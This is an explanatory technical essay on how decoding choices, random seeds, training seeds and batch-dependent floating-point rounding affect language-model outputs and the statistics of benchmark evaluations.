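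P_true is the real distribution of the next word, and Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. The weight λ is close to 1, so Q contributes little. Statisticians call spreading probability this way "smoothing", so Hewitt and colleagues call its removal "desmoothing".

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words but only two can come next, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If λ is 0.8, the lowest value that Hewitt and colleagues suggest as an example, the model gives those two words about 56% and 24%. The remaining 20% is spread over all the other words, at about four in a million each, so plain sampling picks an unsuitable word a fifth of the time. Truncated sampling removes those words and rescales the other two, which restores the original 70% and 30%. In this example, truncated sampling is unbiased relative to the language, and plain sampling is biased.

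Hewitt and colleagues also showed how one unsuitable word can lead to more. They used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text, and smoothed it with a uniform distribution. The model began a sentence about a medical disorder, drew an unsuitable word, and then produced a string of unrelated words. The new four-word context did not appear in the training text, so the next choice depended only on the smoothing.

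A truncation method can err by keeping words that do not belong or by removing words that do. Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p often makes the second error. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. It would remove even a word with a probability of 0.03, which is thousands of times higher than smoothing alone could explain.

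They proposed a method called η-sampling (eta-sampling), which keeps every word whose probability exceeds a threshold:

$$\eta = \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

Here h is the entropy of the next-word distribution, and ε is a small number, such as 0.0009. After "Donald", where the entropy is low, the threshold is 0.0009, which is low enough that other names can still be chosen. If 10,000 words were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0001, and a fixed threshold of 0.0009 would remove them all. The entropy term lowers the threshold to 0.000003, so η-sampling keeps them. In the researchers' experiments, people found long documents written with η-sampling more plausible than those written with earlier methods, and η-sampling was also better at escaping repetition.

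Holtzman and colleagues also found that text from top-p sampling was much closer to human text in predictability than text from plain sampling. This supports cutting off the tail of the distribution, but greedy decoding cuts off far more than the tail. In the two-word example, it changes probabilities of 70% and 30% to 100% and 0%, which is further from actual usage than plain sampling is.

An evaluator studying the model can reply that desmoothing changes the distribution being evaluated. If a network puts 20% of its probability on unsuitable words, truncation hides this. Two networks could produce almost the same text under truncation even if one has a much worse tail. That difference hardly matters to someone who wants good text, but it matters to someone comparing what the networks learned.

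The correction also depends on a simplified picture of the model. Hewitt and colleagues assume that smoothing is weaker when many words are plausible, which they say is probably their "most tenuous" assumption. Truncation also cannot fix wrong proportions among the words it keeps. For a chatbot, it can be unclear what the true distribution would be. An evaluator cannot use a collection of human writing to determine how often a customer-support agent should refuse a refund, and so cannot say that a model's 2% chance of refusing is an error in the tail.

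### How far users can choose the decoder

These arguments assume that evaluators can choose a decoder, which is less and less true of commercial models. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in four versions, and each model answered every version five times. Every call requested temperature zero, but many of the models did not use it.

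All the requests went through OpenRouter. Some models applied the temperature setting, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open-weight models. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support it, and OpenAI's own service returns an error if a request includes it. OpenRouter accepted such requests and dropped the setting without warning. In one check, Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 and got a normal answer instead of an error. According to DeepSeek's documentation, temperature has no effect on its R1 model. When Akimitsu sent R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero, both answers were correct, but the reasoning was different and its length differed by about 13%.

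Differences in decoding may explain part of one of the study's findings. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to some of the problems and measured how consistently each model repeated its final answer, on a scale where 1 means the same answer all five times. With the passage, models that reason by default were slightly less consistent, scoring 0.015 lower. Models with no reasoning mode scored about 0.017 higher, often repeating one wrong answer. Akimitsu attributes the contrast to reasoning, but at least some of the reasoning models were sampling at their default settings, while some of the others were decoding greedily or nearly so. A confusing passage could make answers more varied in both groups, and greedy decoding would hide that variation. The decoding differences are less of a problem for the main result, a loss of 12 percentage points in accuracy, because it compares each model with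 itself.

Akimitsu lists Claude models that run without extended reasoning among those that apply temperature zero. This can only be true of models older than Opus 4.7, because Anthropic began returning an error for non-default sampling settings with that model. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic also advises developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for its newest models.

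The same request can also produce different results depending on which service receives it. Anthropic's own service rejects a request that sets Claude Sonnet 5 to temperature zero. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, but the setting has no effect. When a service ignores the setting without returning an error, an evaluator can report a greedy result without having run greedy decoding.

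OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever a model's reasoning is on. They can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many companies' models, confirms that OpenAI rejects requests that set a temperature for GPT-6 Astra. Developers also cannot get log-probabilities, which measure how probable each token was, while reasoning is on. An evaluator then cannot run the model greedily or read its distribution directly, and has to estimate the distribution from repeated samples.

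Google has gradually moved in the same direction. It first recommended a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3. Later, in the Google forum thread *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, Manuel_Cojulun asked why the setting was locked in the company's web tool for developers. The reply was that the lock was intentional, but programmers could still change the temperature in their own code. The software developer Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite now ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and that Google plans to make future generations return an error when these are set.

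An evaluator can check roughly whether a service applies temperature zero by asking the model fifty times for a random number between 1 and 100. If the answers vary widely, the service probably does not apply it.

Outsiders can no longer compare greedy decoding with plain sampling on many of the leading closed models. They can only measure the average score at the company's default settings. That suits evaluators who want to measure the service customers receive. It also estimates the average score under the model's own distribution if the company uses temperature 1 with no truncation, but outsiders usually cannot confirm this. A full comparison is still possible with open-weight models, because whoever runs them controls the decoder.

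### What "biased" means when the choice is deliberate

Someone might call greedy decoding "intentionally biased sampling". Whether this is fair depends on what they mean by "biased", which can refer to a statistical error, prejudice, or a deliberate alteration.

Statistical bias does not depend on the evaluator's intention. If the target is the average over plain samples and the true average is 0.36, a greedy score of 1 is 0.64 too high, whether the evaluator chose greedy decoding carefully or left it on by accident. Disclosing the use of greedy decoding does not change this error, but it does change what readers can conclude. A report that the model's greedy answers were right on 70% of the questions can be accurate even though the broader claim that the model is right 70% of the time may not be.

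Disclosing a bias sometimes lets readers correct it, as when someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy subtracts two from each reading. Readers can't correct greedy decoding this way, because the size and direction of its bias depend on probabilities that the greedy answer doesn't reveal.

A statistical bias need not involve prejudice, which is unfair treatment of some people or groups. For example, a greedy test can misstate a model's arithmetic score without being unfair to anyone. Plain sampling can also reproduce a prejudiced distribution without any statistical bias. But greedy decoding can make a prejudice more visible in the output. If a model gives "he" a 60% probability and "she" 40% in a sentence about a surgeon, greedy decoding will write "he" every time. That result could be unfair even if the developer chose the decoder openly and for unrelated reasons.

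Of the senses of "biased", deliberate alteration fits greedy decoding best. A developer who sets the temperature to zero knowingly replaces the model's distribution with one that puts all its probability on a single token. Unlike someone who loads a die to favor a chosen number, the developer does not pick the token and often does not know in advance what it will be.

Deliberately altered sampling can also give unbiased estimates. Suppose an evaluator samples the A-B-C-D model at temperature 0.5, which lowers the probability of Z from 0.40 to about 0.30. If the evaluator knows each text's probability at both temperatures, they can count every C or D answer as about 1.34 answers, which brings the average back to 0.40. Statisticians call this importance sampling and often use it to study rare outcomes with fewer samples. It fails with greedy decoding because C and D never appear, so there are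 no C or D answers to reweight.

Greedy decoding can literally be "intentionally biased", but the phrase is a poor description because it suggests that someone wanted a particular result. It better describes an evaluator who tries several decoders and reports only the highest-scoring one, even if that one is plain sampling.

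## What fixing a random seed does and does not change

Fixing the random seed makes one draw from the model's distribution repeatable. It does not change the distribution, as greedy decoding does, so the two practices lead to different errors.

### From a seed to a token

A pseudo-random number generator stores a number, its state, and computes each new state from the last one by a fixed rule. A toy generator might multiply the state by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Dividing each new state by 16 gives a number between 0 and 1. With the seed 1, the states are 8, 11, 10 and 5, and the numbers are 0.5, 0.6875, 0.625 and 0.3125. With the seed 2, the first two numbers are 0.8125 and 0.25. This generator repeats itself after 16 numbers. Real generators have much larger states and scramble them more thoroughly, but they also follow a fixed rule.

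The decoder also needs a rule for turning a number into a token. Hydari and Iqbal describe a simple one, interval lookup, with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Laid end to end, these probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The toy generator's first number for seed 1 is 0.5, which lies between 0.30 and 0.60, so the decoder picks the third token. It adds that token to the text, the network computes a new distribution, and the decoder uses the next number, 0.6875, to pick a token from the new distribution.

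The seed fixes only the random numbers. A different prompt changes where the line is cut, so the same 0.5 can pick an unrelated token. Aboulalaâ points out that any order of the pieces gives each token the right probability, but a particular number can pick different tokens under different orders. In the example, 0.6875 picks the fourth token, but it would pick the third if the program first sorted the tokens from most to least probable.

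Programs can also use up random numbers at different rates. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them, which takes extra random numbers. According to *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026), vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, computes each accept-or-reject number from the request's seed and the token's position, so that number doesn't depend on how many came before it. A seed is therefore meaningful only together with the software that uses it. On a hosted service, the probabilities can also shift slightly between runs, so the same random number can select a different token.

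### Sampling by taking the largest number

Interval lookup needs running totals across the whole vocabulary, which is awkward on graphics chips, since they are fastest when they can treat every token separately. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern programs for running language models use the Gumbel-max trick instead. The program draws a number U between 0 and 1 for every token, converts it into noise, G = −log(−log U), and picks

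$$\arg\max_i\,(z_i + T\,G_i)$$

where z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Here is the customer-support agent's choice at temperature 1, using the toy generator with the seed 5:

| Token | Logit | U | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.9375 | 2.74 | 4.09 |
| Ask | 1.0 | 0.875 | 2.01 | 3.01 |
| Deny | -1.0 | 0.5625 | 0.55 | -0.45 |

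"Escalate" has the largest sum, so the decoder picks it, although "look up" has the highest logit.

This picks tokens in the right proportions. −log U behaves like the wait for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Dividing it by e^z gives the wait for an event that happens e^z times a minute on average, and the token with the largest sum has the shortest wait. "Look up" events happen 12.182 times a minute, out of 19.125 for all four tokens together. The first event is therefore a "look up" with probability 12.182/19.125, or 0.637, which is its softmax probability.

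A decoder that uses an argmax may be greedy or may be an exact sampler, so finding the word "argmax" in a program's code doesn't show which it is. Greedy decoding takes the largest logit, while the Gumbel-max trick takes the largest sum of logit and noise. The two coincide at T = 0, where the noise drops out. Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, built an exact sampler that never computes the probabilities. It splits the vocabulary into blocks, keeps the largest sum from each, and takes the largest of those. This cut the time per token by up to 10% on the models they tested.

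Interval lookup and Gumbel-max both sample correctly, but small changes in the distribution affect them differently. Suppose the first of the four tokens falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the fourth rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The second and third keep their probabilities, but their intervals shift down by 0.05, so a draw of 0.27 now picks the third token instead of the second. Gumbel-max cannot switch between those two, because their relative probabilities and their noise are unchanged, so the one with the higher score still has the higher score.

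The noise is useful in itself because someone can store it and apply it to different logits. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that infers noise values that could have produced a student's text, then changes the model's input and generates an alternative version with the same noise.

Karvonen and colleagues use a shared random seed to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Given the seed, a checker can compute which token should appear at each position of the company's text. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match, and small differences in arithmetic explain the rest. The method almost perfectly detected a model with its numbers rounded to 4 bits, using at most 300 tokens of output. Without a shared seed, a checker could only test whether the text was plausible for the model, and many different texts would pass that test.

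### One seed is one fair draw

Fixing the seed, prompt, network and software determines the output. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a computer simulation of a random process, which anyone can rerun exactly with the same seed. The process remains random in the sense that matters for statistics, because a different seed would give a different run.

The toy generator has only 16 possible seeds, so we can check them all. In the A-B-C-D example, the first token is A, B, C or D with probabilities 0.36, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20. Across the 16 seeds, the first number takes each multiple of 1/16 from 0 to 15/16 exactly once, so interval lookup picks A for six seeds (37.5%), B for four (25%), and C and D for three each (18.75%). These proportions are about as close to the probabilities as 16 seeds can get. A real generator has so many possible seeds that the difference is negligible.

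If f(r) is the text that seed r produces and s is its score, then for a good generator

$$\text{average over seeds of } s(f(r)) \approx \sum_y P(y)\,s(y) = \mu$$

This is the same average over plain samples that greedy decoding can miss. One seed, chosen without regard to its results, gives one fair draw from the model's distribution. Its score can be far from μ, but the error comes from variance, and averaging over more seeds reduces it. (This assumes that the decoder samples at temperature 1 without truncation. With other settings, the average over seeds is the average for those settings.)

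An evaluator who always uses seed 42 makes the same error every time, because the result for that seed is off by a fixed amount. In a sense this is bias, but bias is properly a property of a procedure, and the procedure here is to pick a seed blindly and run the model. Seed 42 is no more likely to give too high a score than any other blindly chosen seed. A second evaluator would get a new draw by using seed 43, but would get the same answer again with greedy decoding.

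On the earlier set of 100 questions, each of which the model answers correctly 60% of the time, greedy decoding scored 100%. A single seeded run, with a separate draw for each question, scores 60% on average with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so its score will almost certainly be much closer to the model's average than the greedy score is.

### Choosing the best seed

Seeds do introduce bias when someone chooses them by their results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On the 100-question test, the effect would look roughly like this:

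| Seeds tried | Best result, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 65.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.3% |

Rerunning the winning seed with the same software gives 67.5% again, so replicating the result doesn't show that the score was inflated by picking the best of ten seeds. Testing on new questions could show this, because the winning seed has no advantage on them and its expected score returns to 60%.

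A person can search for favorable seeds without meaning to. Suppose someone rewords a prompt, reruns the test and keeps the change if the score rises. Even with a fixed seed, each rewording draws a new sample, because it changes the token probabilities and the same random numbers can then select different tokens. Some of the higher scores will be due to luck rather than better wording.

### Using the same seed for every question

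A subtler mistake is to restart the generator with the same seed before each question. This can easily happen when an evaluator sends each question as a separate request with the same seed. Each answer is still a fair draw, so the average score over seeds remains unbiased. But the answers now depend on the same random numbers, so their errors may no longer cancel.

In the worst case, all 100 questions have one-token answers and the right one always occupies the interval from 0 to 0.6. The same random number then determines every answer, so the model gets all the questions right if the number is below 0.6 and all of them wrong otherwise. The average score is still 60%, but the standard deviation is 49 percentage points instead of 4.9. An evaluator who assumed that the draws were independent would report a margin of error that is far too small.

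Real tests are less extreme. For n questions that each have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their scores, the variance of the test score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation in the example from 4.9 to about 16 points, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 6.9. Shared random numbers probably matter most for short answers with the same format, such as a letter from A to D. Long answers soon diverge, and the same random number then leads to unrelated tokens. The correlation can also be negative, and the errors then cancel more than usual. An evaluator can avoid sharing random numbers between questions and keep the test repeatable by giving each question its own seed, for example by combining a base seed with the question's number.

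Changing the seed can also create false confidence if the decoder ignores it. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model with different seeds at temperature zero. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. A greedy decoder uses no random numbers, so this spread presumably comes from elsewhere in the system. *VANTAGE-Bench* rightly warns against using the spread as a margin of error when comparing models, since it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

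### Starting noise in image models

Diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video, show more clearly that a deterministic process can preserve a distribution. To generate an image, the program starts with random noise, determined by the seed, and removes it over many steps. Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step, and Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes this added noise as the usual source of variety in generated images.

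A sampler called DDIM (short for "denoising diffusion implicit models") can leave out the fresh noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the program uses this to estimate the clean image. It then mixes the two estimates again with a little less noise:

$$x_{\text{next}} = a\,\hat{x} + b\,\hat{\epsilon}$$

Here x̂ is the estimated clean image, ε̂ is the estimated noise, and a and b are fixed numbers for that step. Nothing in this formula is random, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the finished image.

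With a deterministic sampler, the model can still produce different images from different starting noise, and it does not favor the most probable image. Suppose each image is a single number, and 30% of the training images are cats and 70% are dogs. The starting noise is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which is below −0.52 about 30% of the time. An ideal deterministic sampler turns every starting value below −0.52 into a cat and every value above it into a dog. Each starting value always gives the same result, but random starting values still give 30% cats and 70% dogs. A real sampler only approximates these proportions because it takes a limited number of steps and relies on an imperfect network, not because the noise is fixed.

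Starting every image from the single most probable noise, which is all zeros, would be a closer counterpart to greedy decoding. In the example, this gives a dog every time. But all zeros is a strange starting point, because it is as untypical as a hundred heads in a row from the biased coin. If the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, a random draw almost always has a length close to 128 (the square root of 16,384), while all zeros has a length of zero.

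### Giving two models the same luck

Sharing random numbers across models can make a comparison more precise, although sharing them across questions can make a test less precise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the example of two identical models. If each model has its own random numbers, one may well score higher by luck, but if both use the same numbers, they produce the same text and always tie.

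The method, coupled generation, gives both models the same Gumbel noise for each token position. Each model still samples from its own distribution, so its average score does not change. Only the pairing of the outputs does. If R₁ and R₂ are the two scores on a question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(R_1 - R_2) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R_1 - R_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_1, R_2)$$

where the covariance is the one under shared noise. It is positive if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws.

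Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model gives the right one with probability 0.60 and the other with probability 0.65. With independent draws, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675. With shared noise, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so the two differ in only 5% of draws and the variance falls to 0.0475. An evaluator then needs about a tenth as many samples to estimate the difference with the same precision.

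The reduction in samples was smaller in the experiments. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about computer science. With coupling, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between the models to within about 0.034. They needed up to 75% fewer for more similar models, but coupling gave essentially no reduction for very different ones, because shared noise no longer produced correlated scores. Coupling also requires that the models share a vocabulary and that the evaluator can control the sampling.

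The researchers acknowledge that, for a question with a one-token answer, an evaluator with that much access could read the probabilities directly and skip the sampling. Coupling is more useful for longer answers, where no one can add up the probabilities of all the correct texts. The researchers report similar results on tests of math word problems and programming.

Coupling can also change rankings when a judge compares the models' answers in pairs. In one of their examples, three models answer two questions, and each question has a good and a bad answer. The table gives each model's chance of the good answer, and how often its answer beats another model's:

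| Model | Good answer, first question | Good answer, second question | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

With independent draws, model 3 ranks first and model 1 last, but with coupled draws, model 1 ranks first and model 2 last. These rankings come from exact win rates, so drawing more samples would not make them agree.

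The researchers suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may come from the randomness of generation. In this example, though, the disagreement depends on the win rate treating a tie the same as a loss. Coupling creates more ties because the models give the same answer more often. If a tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank model 1 first, model 3 second and model 2 last, which matches the order of their average chances of giving the good answer (0.70, 0.695 and 0.69).

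The effect was modest with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge six Llama models' answers to 500 questions. Three of the models were compressed versions of the largest. With independent draws, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version were statistically tied for first place, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With coupled draws, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone. The order of the other models did not change.

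### Seeds that select a network

A seed can also affect training. According to Raschka, the random elements of training include the network's initial weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Each training seed therefore produces a different network. An evaluator who decodes greedily or averages over a thousand decoding seeds is still testing only one of these networks.

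Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered this problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, a statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different algorithms. This split shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also reported only their best runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known code collections included a search for the best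 seed.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured the spread on a much larger scale. (The code in the title sets the seed to 3407.) Picard trained a small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, at 30 seconds per run. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%. If the results were normally distributed, the expected best of 10,000 would be about 90.9%, so the best seed's score was no higher than chance would predict.

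Most seeds scored close to the average, but the 1.82-point gap between the best and worst was large enough to pass for a publishable advance. Picard also fine-tuned three larger pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, with 50 seeds each, and found a gap of about half a point. Picard argues that researchers can inadvertently search for lucky seeds through trial and error, and that peer review then favors the luckiest results.

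Fully trained CIFAR-10 networks that score well because of a lucky training seed are hardly better than average on other test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, did 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths, including no training at all. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did best on one half also did well on the other. After full training, the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

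A fully trained network's errors on different images are nearly independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two were independent, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. A network that scores higher than the others has therefore been lucky on these particular images, much as a decoding seed can be lucky. The differences between networks were real when training was short or unstable, or when the test images came from a different source than the training images.

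Researchers disagree about how to use seeds. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that 48 used seeds in a way he considers risky. Half of those used a single fixed seed, often for replicability, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other training setting, because results from a single untuned seed will underestimate what a method can achieve.

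Tuning the seed makes sense if some seeds produce networks that are better on new data, as can happen when training is unstable. If Jordan's result holds, tuning mostly selects networks that happen to score well on the tuning data. A separate test set prevents the reported score from being inflated, but it cannot make the chosen network better. Bethard's objection to varying only the seed applies when the question is how a method performs across different settings, because those runs are a biased sample of what the method could produce. They are the right sample for measuring how much the results of one fixed training recipe vary.

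### Training seeds in language models

Training a language model many times is expensive, so these studies use fewer seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Scores were similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where training became unstable and accuracy dropped.

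Models with similar scores still gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only about 0.5 between models trained with different seeds. On questions with four equally common answers, two models with that kappa would agree about 62.5% of the time. A greedy answer to a particular question may therefore depend on the training seed even when the overall score barely does.

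Newer studies with larger models disagree about how much scores vary between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. The method it tests, a first stage of training on artificial sequences, raised these averages by 1.7 to 1.9 points, so the seed could not explain the gain. However, the method's effect on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported either harm or benefit. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds, and these differences remained substantial when the order of the training data was fixed and only the initial weights varied.

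Further training of an existing model can also be sensitive to the seed. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation across three training seeds was mostly between one and three points, but reached 6.9 on programming. These estimates are rough because they come from only three seeds.

Training runs with nearly the same average error on familiar data can differ much more on unfamiliar data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech-recognition model. On recordings held out from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, recordings from a wide range of volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The order of the training data is the likely cause, since all six runs began with the same weights and the spread did not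 come from dropout. This fits Jordan's exception for test data from a different source.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training methods using a single run of each. The researchers then varied only the training seed, with greedy decoding and a fixed test of 1,000 questions. The spread in scores was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error from the choice of questions. Some of the differences they had attributed to their methods were smaller than the differences between two runs of the same method.

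## Why identical requests can get different answers at temperature zero

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different texts at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers. Horace He reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", and further differences later in the answers produced the 80 texts.

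Identical requests can get different answers at temperature zero because computers round as they add, which makes the total depend on the order of addition. On a busy server, that order depends on how many other people are using the model.

### The order of addition

Neural networks store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. In ordinary arithmetic, 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20 equals 0.1 in any order. A computer that first adds 0.1 to 10^20 gets exactly 10^20, because the format keeps too few digits to include the 0.1, and subtracting 10^20 then leaves zero. If it computes 10^20 − 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

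Thinking Machines Lab also added 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the lab got 102 different totals, all within about 10^-16 of zero.

Those calculations used a precise format, but language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely. In BF16, a common one, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078 after rounding. But 1 + 0.0016 rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

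Each logit is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and the numbers in those products come from many earlier sums. Rounding differences anywhere in the network can therefore reach the logits.

### Why the order changes

A common explanation is that graphics chips (GPUs) work in parallel. Several cores may each compute part of one sum. If each core added its part to the total as soon as it finished, the order of the additions would depend on which core finished first.

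Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order in which parallel GPU cores finish does not explain why language models give different answers to identical requests. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, even though the cores were working in parallel. Some GPU programs add numbers in order of arrival, but the ones that compute a language model's logits normally don't. Either one core does an entire sum, or several cores each sum a fixed share and the program combines their results in a fixed order.

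The size of the batch changes the order of addition. A server processes several users' requests together because this makes better use of the GPU. When the batch is large, there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the program divides each sum among several cores. For a sum of 1,000 terms, one core might add them all from first to last, or four cores might add 250 each and then combine their totals. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

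To demonstrate this, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first row in a batch of 2,048. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, which is small relative to the running totals in these sums, which reach about a billion. Rerunning the script on the same machine gives the same difference. The calculation is repeatable for each batch size, but it lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests are processed with it.

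*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways the batch affects the arithmetic. When the batch grows, the server may switch to a different program for the same operation, and the two programs can round the same sum differently. The server may also reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words. Processing 150 tokens at once groups the terms differently from processing 100 at once and then 50 one by one.

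Xin and colleagues tested how traffic affects answers from models running on SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers. With greedy decoding, changing only the amount of traffic changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems.

### Whether other users' requests are part of the input

According to Thinking Machines Lab, four apparently conflicting statements are all true. Some GPU programs are nondeterministic, but all the programs that compute a language model's logits are deterministic. The server that runs them can also be called deterministic, yet its results are nondeterministic for anyone who uses it.

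The first two statements are about different programs, so they don't conflict. The last two depend on what counts as input. If x is a user's request and B is the rest of the batch, the server's output is

$$y = F(x, B)$$

F is a deterministic function of x and B, so an operator who replays both gets the same y. A user who resends x at a busier time gets a different B, and possibly a different y. In the terms used earlier, the server is deterministic if other users' requests count as part of the input, but it is not repeatable for its users.

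Other users' requests affect the answer only through their number and length, not their wording, because these change how the server arranges its sums. Servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs instead of GPUs have the same problem.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Most rounding differences have no effect on greedy decoding, because the same token still has the highest logit. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a change. If z(v) is the logit of token v in one run and Δz(v) is how much it changes in another run, the top token v₁ loses its place when some other token v satisfies

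$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(v_1) > z(v_1) - z(v)$$

To overtake the leader, another token must gain on it by more than the leader's advantage. For the second-placed token, that advantage is the top-two margin. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching between two 16-bit formats changed a typical logit by about 0.026, so the gap between two logits typically changed by about 0.037. The customer-support agent's margin of 1.15 is much larger, so a change of that size would not alter its top token. Two tokens with probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5% have a margin of only 0.02, so they could easily swap places.

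Yuan and colleagues show a swap of this kind. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two logits fell from about 0.125 to almost zero. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could explain the change.

Longer texts have more chances to diverge. If each token has a 1-in-1,000 chance of flipping to a different one, a text of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of at least one flip, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 63% chance. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because their outputs are long.

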